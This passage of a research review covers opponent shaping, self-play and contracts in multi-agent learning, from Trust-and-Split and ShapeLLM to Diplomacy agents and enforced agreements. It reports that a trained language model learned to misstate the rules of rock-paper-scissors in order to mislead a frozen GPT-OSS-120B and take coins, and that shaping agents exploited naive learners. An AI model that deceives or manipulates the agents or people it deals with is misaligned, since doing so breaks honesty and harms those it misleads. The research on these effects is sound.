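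The researchers tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose the smallest that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. Richer games may therefore need stronger shaping, though three values in three games are not much evidence. There is also a limit to how high the weight can go.

### Cooperation and exploitation in Trust-and-Split

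In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played tit-for-tat. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of what full cooperation would give, and lost little against an opponent that always asked for everything. They responded to greedy moves less consistently in Split No-Comm than in the prisoner's dilemma. One greedy move could lead to lasting defection, but in one published game the agent defected for two rounds and then went back to cooperating.

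No fixed rule can play Trust-and-Split, because the players have to understand messages. Piche and colleagues therefore trained agents for comparison, using naive training to produce greedy ones and training on the sum of both players' rewards to produce cooperative ones. The table gives the average reward per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
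| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were very easy to exploit. Against a greedy partner, an agent that claimed everything with the better hand and nothing with the weaker one would average 25. These agents earned only 17.5, so they probably gave up coins even in some rounds when they had the better hand.

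Advantage Alignment did much better against the greedy agent. An agent that trusted the greedy agent in the first round and then always claimed everything would score about 27.3 against 30.0, which is close to the actual result. Most of the greedy agent's lead therefore probably comes from Advantage Alignment's initial trust. An agent that never took this risk could not start cooperating with its own copies.

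The 41.6 is an average over eight training runs, two of which ended in greedy play. If those two earned about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, which is close to full cooperation. The main weakness seems to be that training sometimes fails altogether.

The successful agents used what they were told, claiming close to ten coins when they had the better hand and close to none when they had the weaker one. In one published game, the partner claimed all ten coins with the weaker hand, and the agent did the same in the next round. Once the partner went back to yielding the coins when it had the weaker hand, so did the agent. The researchers also informally tried describing hands in different ways and found that the agents coped well, but the rewards in the table all come from games between language models.

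### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Self-play gives a greedy agent no chance to look for its opponent's weaknesses, so Piche and colleagues froze one player and trained a naive learner against it. Their first target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model far larger than the models they trained. The learner learned to exploit it, partly by misstating which hand was stronger. In a published game, the learner gets the rules of rock-paper-scissors wrong in its own favour, says it values the coins more, and claims them. GPT-OSS-120B accepts this, and its written reasoning covers the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the other player might be misleading it.

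A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, had a similar result. The learner, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, did badly at first but began to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, and its lead kept growing.

Any player could have noticed that this claim was false, because everybody knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-OSS-120B also ran at its low reasoning setting, so it might have caught the error at a higher one. It's unclear whether the claim counts as a lie, since training rewards a profitable falsehood whether or not the agent represents it as false. But it probably misled the other model, to the learner's benefit. The learner started to mislead when it was paired with a partner that believed its messages. The same kind of training had produced truthful messages in self-play, where greedy partners ignored them and lying would have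 gained nothing.

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model a better bargainer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned two-party bargaining with the economic value of its deals as the reward. In held-out negotiations, it earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also did well against stronger opponents it had not met in training, whereas the learner in Trust-and-Split had practised on the model it exploited. These results measure how much of a deal's value the model captured, so they don't show how often it misled anyone, or whether GPT-5.4 would believe a false claim about rock-paper-scissors.

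Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new naive learners against them. The learners could not exploit the agents and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned the highest reward against an agent that retaliates. This is strong evidence that the agents resist exploitation, since the learners trained specifically against them. However, the evidence applies only to the six runs that had succeeded, and a more capable learner might find a weakness that these learners missed.

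The result also shows that a selfish learner can become cooperative without changing how it is trained, if its partner reciprocates. Self-play does not provide such a partner, because both sides become greedy together.

### Failed runs and missing difficulties

Training failed fairly often. Besides the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split, two of eight runs in Split No-Comm stayed at the payoff of permanent defection, and one in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. In the bad runs, the probabilities the system calculated during training stopped matching those it had used to generate the text. The updates became unreliable and the agents' language deteriorated, often until they could no longer follow the required format. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3, diverged.

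The method needs the opponent's rewards during training. These are easy to get in self-play, but the method can't be trained directly against a company's negotiating agent whose goals are private. To prepare for such an opponent, researchers would have to specify a plausible reward for it beforehand.

Advantage Alignment agents also partly exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally, though agents trained with the same method had cooperated with such partners in the Coin Game. A company may not consider exploiting such partners a flaw in its bargaining agent, but the result means that an agent can resist exploitation and still exploit others.

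Trust-and-Split also leaves out several things that make negotiation difficult. It has two players, one message each per round and eleven possible claims, from zero to ten coins. Both players see the true hands after every round, so an agent can detect a false claim about a hand and respond in the next round. In Diplomacy, players can compare a promise with the orders that follow, but they may never find out what somebody told a third player.

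If lies stay hidden, an agent has to consider what its opponent believes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) makes these beliefs the target of shaping: the agent predicts how its actions will change them over several steps, then adjusts its policy to shift them in whichever direction raises its reward. The agent can do this by encouraging cooperation, hiding information or confusing its opponent. The method could improve play in controlled mixed-motive games, but in richer hidden-role games the results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated future rewards and on the size of the gradients.

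### ShapeLLM

The agents in Trust-and-Split influence an opponent within ten rounds. ShapeLLM, which Garcia Segura and colleagues developed, works over a longer period by influencing what the opponent learns from one game to the next. It adapts M-FOS and SHAPER. Language models usually lack the running memory in which SHAPER keeps its record of the opponent, so ShapeLLM writes the record into the prompt:

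1. A shaper and a naive learner play 20 rounds of a simple game, five copies at a time.
2. The naive learner updates its parameters.
3. They play again, until they have completed five episodes. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a count of how often each combination of moves has occurred since the first episode.
4. The shaper updates its parameters to increase its total reward over all five episodes.

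Both players in ShapeLLM are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Each move is a single token, such as C or D, and the players can't send messages. In this respect, it is a smaller test than Trust-and-Split, even though it uses language models. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
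| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A lone defector receives 4 in this prisoner's dilemma, so the shaper got almost the maximum. It defected nearly all the time while its opponent kept cooperating. This outcome is even more one-sided than under the extortion strategies from the earlier section, where the victim still gains by giving in. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. Perhaps it had nearly stopped trying defection by then, and so had little chance of learning that defecting would give it a higher payoff.

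The shaper also did well against opponents with different starting habits, earning between 3.95 and 3.99. Presenting the payoffs as a table in the prompt reduced its reward to 3.50. The researchers tuned the shaper's learning settings for each game and, in some cases, for each opponent, but mostly left the opponents' settings at their defaults. Someone trying to exploit an unfamiliar system might not be able to tune the shaper this way.

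A longer record of play did not explain the result. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the moves within each episode, both still ended up with 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the player with the count averaged 2.60 against 1.38, but the advantage reversed to 1.00 against 3.00 when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves. The new letters changed how often the other player swerved at the start, which determined who ended up giving way.

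Shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, where each player scores 4 if they hunt a stag together, 1 for hunting hares, and 0 for hunting a stag alone. Naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, but with a shaper they consistently learned to hunt stags. The shaper only had to pursue its own interest to produce this result, because the best outcome for it was also the best for its opponent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation required changing the shaper's reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, making mutual cooperation more rewarding than exploiting the opponent, and the shaper then led the naive learner to cooperate. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but the equilibrium was then for the shaper to cooperate while the opponent defected. Summed rewards had the same weakness in Trust-and-Split.

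Most language models do not update their parameters during a conversation, so outside the laboratory the immediate risk from ShapeLLM is probably limited to systems that retrain on their own interactions.

### Varied partners instead of a shaping term

A model can also adapt to its opponent within a game by responding to what has happened so far, without any change to its parameters. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this ability can lead selfish agents to cooperate without a shaping term. They trained small sequence models, which process the whole history of play much as a language model processes text, in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the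 previous round. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they were facing.

The agents learned to cooperate even with naive training. The researchers then separated the process into steps to explain why:

1. An agent that meets many kinds of opponent learns to work out which kind it is facing and to play the best response.
2. This adaptability makes it vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained another against it, the second learned to extort cooperation from the first.
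3. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

Agents no longer cooperated when they did not need to identify their opponent. Those that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did those that received information about their opponent at the start of each game.

This fits the collapse that Piche and colleagues saw in self-play, and may also explain why their buffer was not enough without the shaping term. Earlier copies of an agent that is becoming greedy probably play much as it does now, so the agent gains little from learning to tell opponents apart. Randomly chosen opponents, by contrast, include some that reward cooperation and others that never do. The two experiments also differ in game length and model type, so this explanation still needs a direct test, such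 as training language models in Trust-and-Split with a much wider range of partners.

Weis and colleagues argue that their approach should scale well because language models already adapt to what they read and train on very diverse material. Their own agents were small and played only the prisoner's dilemma, without messages. Varied opponents are easy to generate for that game because five probabilities describe each one. Researchers cannot randomly sample negotiators in the same way, and a poor selection might leave out tactics that an agent will meet later. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play can sustain cooperation between existing language models, but that this cooperation deteriorates drastically when the other players vary.

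## Self-play and planning in Diplomacy without messages

The language models in Trust-and-Split chose among eleven claims, whereas a player in no-press Diplomacy has far too many sets of orders to list and can't discuss them with anyone. The agents that learned to play this game well used methods from game solving, the line of research behind the strong programs for chess, Go and poker, rather than changed rewards or opponent shaping. Most also relied on records of human games, and all considered only a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

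### Imitating people one order at a time

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to predict human players' orders in a dataset of 156,468 games. The network takes in the board and the orders from the last movement phase, which help to show who is allied with whom. It chooses an order for one unit at a time, based partly on the orders it has already chosen, in a sequence that keeps neighbouring units close together. For ten units with 26 options each, the network makes ten choices among 26 options instead of one choice among $26^{10}$.

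Given the correct earlier orders, DipNet predicted 61% of individual orders, and it got a power's complete set right 23.5% of the time. It beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules. A single DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, the best of the older programs, while a single Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets.

Most of the later tests also put one agent in a game with six copies of another. In these tests, if a game has no outright winner, each player's score is usually the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Players who finish with 16, 10 and 8 centres get 61%, 24% and 15%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

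Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by self-play, using an ordinary policy-gradient method, but its skill rating did not improve (28.1 before and 27.4 after).

### Responding to sampled opponents

Self-play first produced clear gains in 2020, with a method that Anthony and colleagues call best response policy iteration. It starts from a network that imitates people and a second network that estimates how good a position is for each player. To choose a move, the agent does the following:

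1. It samples some candidate sets of orders for itself from a policy network.
2. It samples several combinations of orders that the other six players might give.
3. It works out the position that each candidate would lead to against each combination, and averages the estimated values.
4. It plays the candidate with the highest average.

The agent chooses its orders by sampled best response. After many games played this way, the researchers train the policy network to predict the chosen orders and the value network to predict the results, then repeat the process. The agent never has to list its options, but it can find a good move only if the policy network proposes it.

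Training that always responds to the latest policy can cycle, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Anthony and colleagues therefore also tried a version of fictitious play, in which each player responds to the whole history of the others' strategies. One agent trained this way scored 19.4% against six DipNets, and one DipNet scored 0.8% against six of the new agents.

However, the agents soon stopped improving against DipNet, while they kept improving against a mixture of agents trained by similar methods. DipNet is only a stand-in for people, but this suggests that the agents were mostly learning to play with similar agents in later training. They also remained fairly easy to exploit. The strongest opponent the researchers built won 48% of its games against six copies of a trained agent.

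### Searching over a few likely moves

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, did most of the work during the game instead of in training. Their agent, SearchBot, has an imitation policy similar to DipNet's, trained on 46,148 games. On each turn, it uses this policy to set up a much smaller game and looks for an equilibrium in it:

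1. For every power, it lists the most probable sets of orders, usually five for each unit the power has. A power with ten units gets 50 candidates.
2. Each power picks one of its candidates at random, according to its current probabilities.
3. For each power, the algorithm estimates what every other candidate would have earned against the same choices by the other six. It assumes that everyone follows the imitation policy for two or three more movement phases, and then uses a value network.
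4. It updates the probabilities and repeats steps 2 and 3 between 256 and 4,096 times.

The updates use regret matching, a method from poker programs. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it than by playing as it did. If one candidate has a regret of 3 and another a regret of 1, the player next chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Candidates with negative regret get no probability as long as another has positive regret. If each of the seven powers had 50 candidates, there would be about $8 \times 10^{11}$ combinations, but each round of the algorithm evaluates only 350 alternatives.

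SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net with an average score of 26.6%, which placed it 17th of 901 no-press players on the site. Gray and colleagues also invited the first- and second-placed players from the 2017 world championship to play repeatedly against six copies of the same agent. The experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation policy without the search, and 5.7% against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, when they had the most practice, so the order of the games doesn't explain their low score against it.

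Two human experts may still miss weaknesses that training would find. SearchBot needed at least a minute per turn, too slow for training an opponent against it directly, so the researchers trained the opponent against a faster network that imitated SearchBot. The opponent scored at least 42% against this network. Because the network was weaker than SearchBot, it is unclear how much of this vulnerability SearchBot shares.

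### Why self-play loses its guarantee

In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax guarantee holds even between agents that have never played each other. If the game is worth $v$ to the first player under perfect play, an equilibrium strategy earns that player at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and an equilibrium strategy for the second player limits any opponent to at most $v$ on average. Equilibrium strategies from separate training runs therefore give the first player exactly $v$ on average when played against each other. Suitable self-play algorithms converge on such strategies, given enough computation.

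Allies don't have this protection. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, point out that two powers attacking a third must often agree on which unit attacks and which one supports it. Suppose that France and Germany can take a province only if one moves in and the other supports, and that success is worth 1 to each:

| | Germany supports | Germany moves |
|---|---|---|
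| **France moves** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **France supports** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

One training run may settle on France moving and another on Germany moving. Copies from the same run always succeed together. But if France comes from the first run and Germany from the second, both move and neither gets in. More training wouldn't help, because each agent already plays the best response to the partner it expects. France and Germany can't talk, so they can't agree who moves before writing their orders.

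### DORA

To find out how much this matters in practice, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. DORA starts with random networks and plays itself. On each turn, one network proposes candidate moves, regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them, and the networks learn to predict the resulting probabilities and values.

An untrained network proposes few good moves, and random sampling rarely finds better ones. In one position the researchers describe, only two of Austria's possible moves would dislodge a well-placed French unit, and the chance of drawing one at random is about one in a million. DORA therefore takes moves that already look good and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. If a changed move does better against the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the candidates.

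Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA, which had trained without any human games, in a two-player version of Diplomacy. This version, France against Austria, keeps the full map and the enormous number of possible moves. Top players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before 26 official games, in which it averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. The theoretical guarantee applies to exact equilibria and held only loosely for DORA's approximate one. An opponent trained specifically against DORA won 90.5% of the time.

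The seven-player results were very different. The table gives one agent's score against six copies of another. The last agent began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play.

| Single agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Human start, then self-play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

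Any other agent lost badly against six copies of DORA, and SearchBot scored only 1.1%. But a single DORA playing against six SearchBots scored below an equal share. DORA's overall strength can't explain both results, since a weak player would not have held SearchBot to 1.1% and a strong one should have done better against six SearchBots.

Bakhtin and colleagues found further support for the explanation based on conventions when they trained DORA again from a different random start. One copy of the agent from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. Both scores are far below 14.3%, the average among seven players. A difference in skill could not explain both results, because the stronger agent should have scored above the average. The agents from the two runs had learned incompatible ways of playing, although they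 used the same algorithm and rules.

The agent that started from human games did much better in games with SearchBot, which also plays in a human style. But starting from human games was not enough to keep the agent's play human-like, and the researchers got their best results by stopping its training early and never updating the policy that proposed moves during training games.

### Staying close to human play

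In a 2022 tournament with people, a retrained DORA averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The same method had beaten top players when there was nobody to cooperate with. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), who ran the tournament, argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computation would not solve the problem of cooperating with people. A complex game may allow any number of conventions, and people use only a few of them, so an agent needs information about which ones people use.

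Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a way to use that information throughout planning. Their method, piKL, rewards a policy for its expected value and penalizes it for departing from a policy that imitates people. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the imitation policy gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the action's estimated value. The agent chooses the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximize

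$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Increasing $\pi(a)$ slightly changes the total at a rate of

$$Q(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda$$

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action. Otherwise the agent could do better by moving some probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. So $Q(a) - \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ equals some constant $c$, which gives $\log\pi(a) = \log\tau(a) + (Q(a) - c)/\lambda$. The constant affects all actions equally, and therefore

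$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose people choose one action, worth 0, 70% of the time and another, worth 1, 30% of the time. Each action's weight is its imitation probability times its exponential factor, and its new probability is that weight divided by the sum of the weights. At $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.7 and $0.3 \times e \approx 0.815$, so the second action's probability is $0.815/1.515$, or about 54%.

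| $\lambda$ | Weight of the first action | Weight of the second | Probability of the first | Probability of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.332 | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.815 | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 6,608 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The agent plays almost as people do when $\lambda$ is large and nearly always takes the better action when $\lambda$ is small. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the values. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, and a typical choice may change the expected score by only a few hundredths, so even $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps an agent quite close to human play.

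The same formula can help players settle on a convention. Suppose that in the game between France and Germany, people usually let France attack, so the imitation policy has France move 70% of the time and Germany support 70% of the time. Against this Germany, moving is worth 0.7 to France and supporting is worth 0.3. At $\lambda = 0.1$, France then moves with a probability of about 99%. Maximizing value has pushed France further toward the convention that people already favour, whereas self-play from a random start could have reached either one. The formula also never selects an action that has zero probability under the imitation policy, however valuable it is.

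During search, piKL repeats this calculation for all seven players and scores each action by its average value against the choices the others have made so far. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, piKL predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses the same approach to train partners for people, and keeps the imitation policy fixed throughout to stop the agent from drifting away from human conventions.

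### Modelling a range of players

Using a single $\lambda$ means modeling every player as equally careful. Bakhtin and colleagues' DiL-piKL method replaces it with a probability distribution over several values. Each time the algorithm revises a player's policy, it draws a $\lambda$ for that player. The higher the value, the more the player is assumed to follow habit rather than look for the best move.

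The earlier example shows why a mixture can describe people better than a single $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1, the better action has a probability of about 66%. A single $\lambda$ of about 0.66 would give the same probability. Now suppose the better action is worth 10 instead of 1. Under the single $\lambda$, players choose the worse action less than once in a million times. Under the mixture, they still choose it about 23% of the time, because half of them mostly follow habit. People do sometimes make serious mistakes, and an agent that assumes they never do will plan badly.

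The agent can play differently from the players it expects to meet. During the search, it assumes that everyone's $\lambda$ lies between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it picks its own move using 0.0001. On the first turn it uses higher values, which make its openings more varied and more human-like.

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced regret matching with this search in DORA's training loop and kept the imitation policy fixed. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, improved through self-play while still predicting human moves well, whereas the agents without the penalty drifted away from human play during training.

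They tested two versions in the tournament, which had 200 games and 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-Low had trained with a lower range of $\lambda$ than Diplodocus-High. A third agent, BRBot, had learned the best response to the imitation policy. Each game had six people and one agent. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was an agent but not which. The table shows the three highest-ranked people for comparison.

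| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Second person | 4 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| Third person | 5 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The large gap between Diplodocus and DORA is good evidence that the human data mattered, since the two were trained in much the same way. The differences at the top are within the margins of error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap to BRBot was clearer in a separate test against a varied group of agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. One likely reason is that BRBot was trained against an imitation policy that makes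 more blunders than real players do.

### DipLLM

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, applied the same ideas to a general language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The prompt describes the board and the last round of orders in words. The model then writes an order for one unit, adds it to the prompt, and goes on to the next unit. If a power has $D$ units, the probability of a complete set of orders in position $s$ is

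$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi^d(a^d \mid s, a^1,\dots,a^{d-1})$$

DipNet had already written orders one by one. Xu and colleagues added training of each choice toward the piKL policy, and they prove that this can preserve the policy. Suppose two units have two possible orders each, and piKL gives the four combinations weights of 4, 1, 2 and 3. If the first two combinations share a first order, that order should have a probability of (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. The second unit should then have a probability of 4/5 of choosing the order that completes the combination with weight 4. The product is 0.4, which equals that combination's original share of the total weight.

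With many units, adding up the weights of all the ways to continue would take too long, so the training uses only the weight of the complete set of orders recorded in the data. As a result, it follows the theory only approximately.

The researchers generated the data by having DipNet play games and using piKL to estimate the value of its moves. In one comparison, they trained DipLLM and DipNet on the same games. DipLLM was ahead after 100 games and led by 6.7 percentage points after 500. Splitting up the orders greatly improved performance. Against six DipNets, the language model scored 0.2% with neither splitting nor training, 0.8% with training alone, 9.9% with splitting alone, and 29.4% with both.

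In a mixed group of agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, Cicero (Meta's agent for Diplomacy with messages, here playing without them) 20.8%, and DORA 5.7%. None of the agents searched during these games, which saved time but removed much of the older agents' strength. In a separate test against six copies of Cicero that did search, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games. In another test, adding a small search raised DipLLM's score from 16.7% to 20.2%, though the paper names the opponent as Cicero in one place and DipNet in another.

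Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. They estimated this from the number of graphics processors used, because the work on Cicero gives no exact figure. The comparison also leaves out the text used to train Llama and the human games used to train DipNet. DipLLM may well have inherited human conventions from DipNet, but it was not tested against people, and DORA did poorly on that test.

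### Cooperation without a rule for it

These agents' objectives don't reward them for being fair, returning favours or considering what others will learn. They cooperate when the human games contain cooperation and when planning shows that it would improve their expected results. For example, SearchBot's imitation policy takes the previous orders into account. If people tend to attack a neighbour who has just attacked them, the simulated future turns will include some of that retaliation, so SearchBot has a reason to avoid provoking it. But SearchBot changes only its current move and assumes that it will play like the imitation policy afterwards, so it can't plan a long exchange of favours.

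Three expert players judged the agents' moves in the 2022 tournament without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. The sample is small, and their answers reflect how good a partner the agent seemed to be rather than how often it helped other players.

Paquette and colleagues measured cooperation more directly. They measured the share of support orders that went to another power's units and counted how many of those orders were decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without the support. The last column combines the two figures.

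| Players | Support orders that helped another power | Share of those that were decisive | Decisive help per 1,000 support orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often but less usefully. Paquette and colleagues compare this to the failure of naive training in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they suggest the opponent-shaping method LOLA as a remedy. Anthony and colleagues also left opponent shaping to future work, and SearchBot, DORA, Diplodocus and DipLLM don't use it. The comparison is only suggestive, because a more selfish agent would probably offer less support, and DipNet's ineffective support orders may simply not have matched what the other players did.

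The human games point to the same difficulty. People who could exchange private messages supported each other about as often as people who couldn't, but their support was three times as likely to be decisive.

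## Contracts, broken agreements and sanctions

In the human games of Diplomacy with private messages, players were free to break their promises. A promise should be more useful if the other player can rely on it, so several research groups have let learning agents make contracts that the environment enforces. The work on Diplomacy also tested agents without enforcement, to measure how much they gain by breaking agreements and how far retaliation deters them.

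### Contracts that move rewards

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts that transfer reward between agents. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The contract leaves every move available but reduces an agent's reward for some of them.

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

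| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, a player does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, getting −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both players should also want to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get −2 each. The environment makes the payments automatically, so an agent can't sign and then refuse to pay. Voluntary gifts lack this guarantee and can't change a game's equilibria.

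Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if all agents see the full state and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium among selfish agents produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game. But the proposer keeps the entire gain from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could add a signing fee of 1. Both players would then cooperate, but the proposer would get 0 and the other player −2, the same as if the other player had refused. Letting several agents propose contracts isn't a simple fix, because it can bring back equilibria with a lower total reward.

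The experiments used much simpler contracts, each with one adjustable number. In Cleanup, it was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed. In Harvest, it was a penalty of up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. Training had two stages:

1. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts. They learn how to act under each contract and what it is worth to them.
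2. The researchers freeze this behaviour and train only the decisions to propose and accept.

In Cleanup and Harvest with two, four and eight agents, the total reward was at least as high as that of a single controller trained to maximize it, except in Harvest with two agents. Two agents there have so much space that they hardly compete, and agents trained separately did best. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same contracts worked in simple games but did worse in Cleanup with more agents, perhaps because agents had to judge contracts before they knew how to play under them.

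The researchers had already solved part of the problem by hand, though. They needed to know what goes wrong in Harvest to write a contract about picking isolated apples. The agents only had to learn how large the penalty should be.

### Committing to a joint plan

Contracts can also fix the moves themselves. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, added two decisions before each move:

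1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If anyone refuses, each agent chooses freely.

A selfish agent can safely commit to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma because its commitment binds it only if the other player commits too. Each agent learns one policy for proposing, one for committing and one for acting without an agreement. The training also accounts for how an agent's proposal changes the others' willingness to commit.

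In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. They rejected any plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected, which protected them from exploitation. But they accepted the reverse, so they would exploit a partner that offered to cooperate unconditionally.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the method of Christoffersen and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, and it ended in mutual defection, although it had reached full cooperation in the original experiments. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts, which suggests that the earlier success depended heavily on the original researchers' choice of contracts.

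In another of their games, a player who yields alone in a round gets −1 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. No agreement about a single round benefits both players, but when the researchers allowed commitments over several rounds, the agents learned to take turns yielding, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

The method also worked in a game where up to ten players could each contribute to a common fund. The agents unanimously accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. Training in this version penalized proposals that left any agent worse off than acting independently, so the agents weren't learning from self-interest alone.

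Neither kind of contract suits standard Diplomacy, where players have no points to transfer and divide a fixed total. Any change to the expected result would leave at least one player worse off, and that player would have a reason to reject a plan that needed everyone's agreement. An alliance therefore needs a contract that binds only its members.

Hughes and colleagues had studied this case in small constant-sum games. In one three-player game, the odd one out gets nothing. Two naive learners copied a third player who always repeated the same action, although both would have gained by switching together. A contract between the two removes the risk of switching alone. In a simple model of economic competition, agents that could make such contracts outperformed agents that couldn't.

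### Two ways to negotiate in Diplomacy

*Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a Diplomacy competition in which programs negotiated over orders and could not break their promises. Kramár and colleagues later compared binding and non-binding deals by adding a formal way to negotiate to agents that had learned to play without messages. Anthony and colleagues had developed these agents, which choose moves by sampled best response.

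A contract here restricts the orders that two players may give in the next turn. It can forbid a move, require one, or specify what every unit must do. If the players' sets of possible orders are $A_i$ and $A_j$, the contract is a pair of subsets, $R_i$ and $R_j$, and a player breaks it by giving an order outside their own subset.

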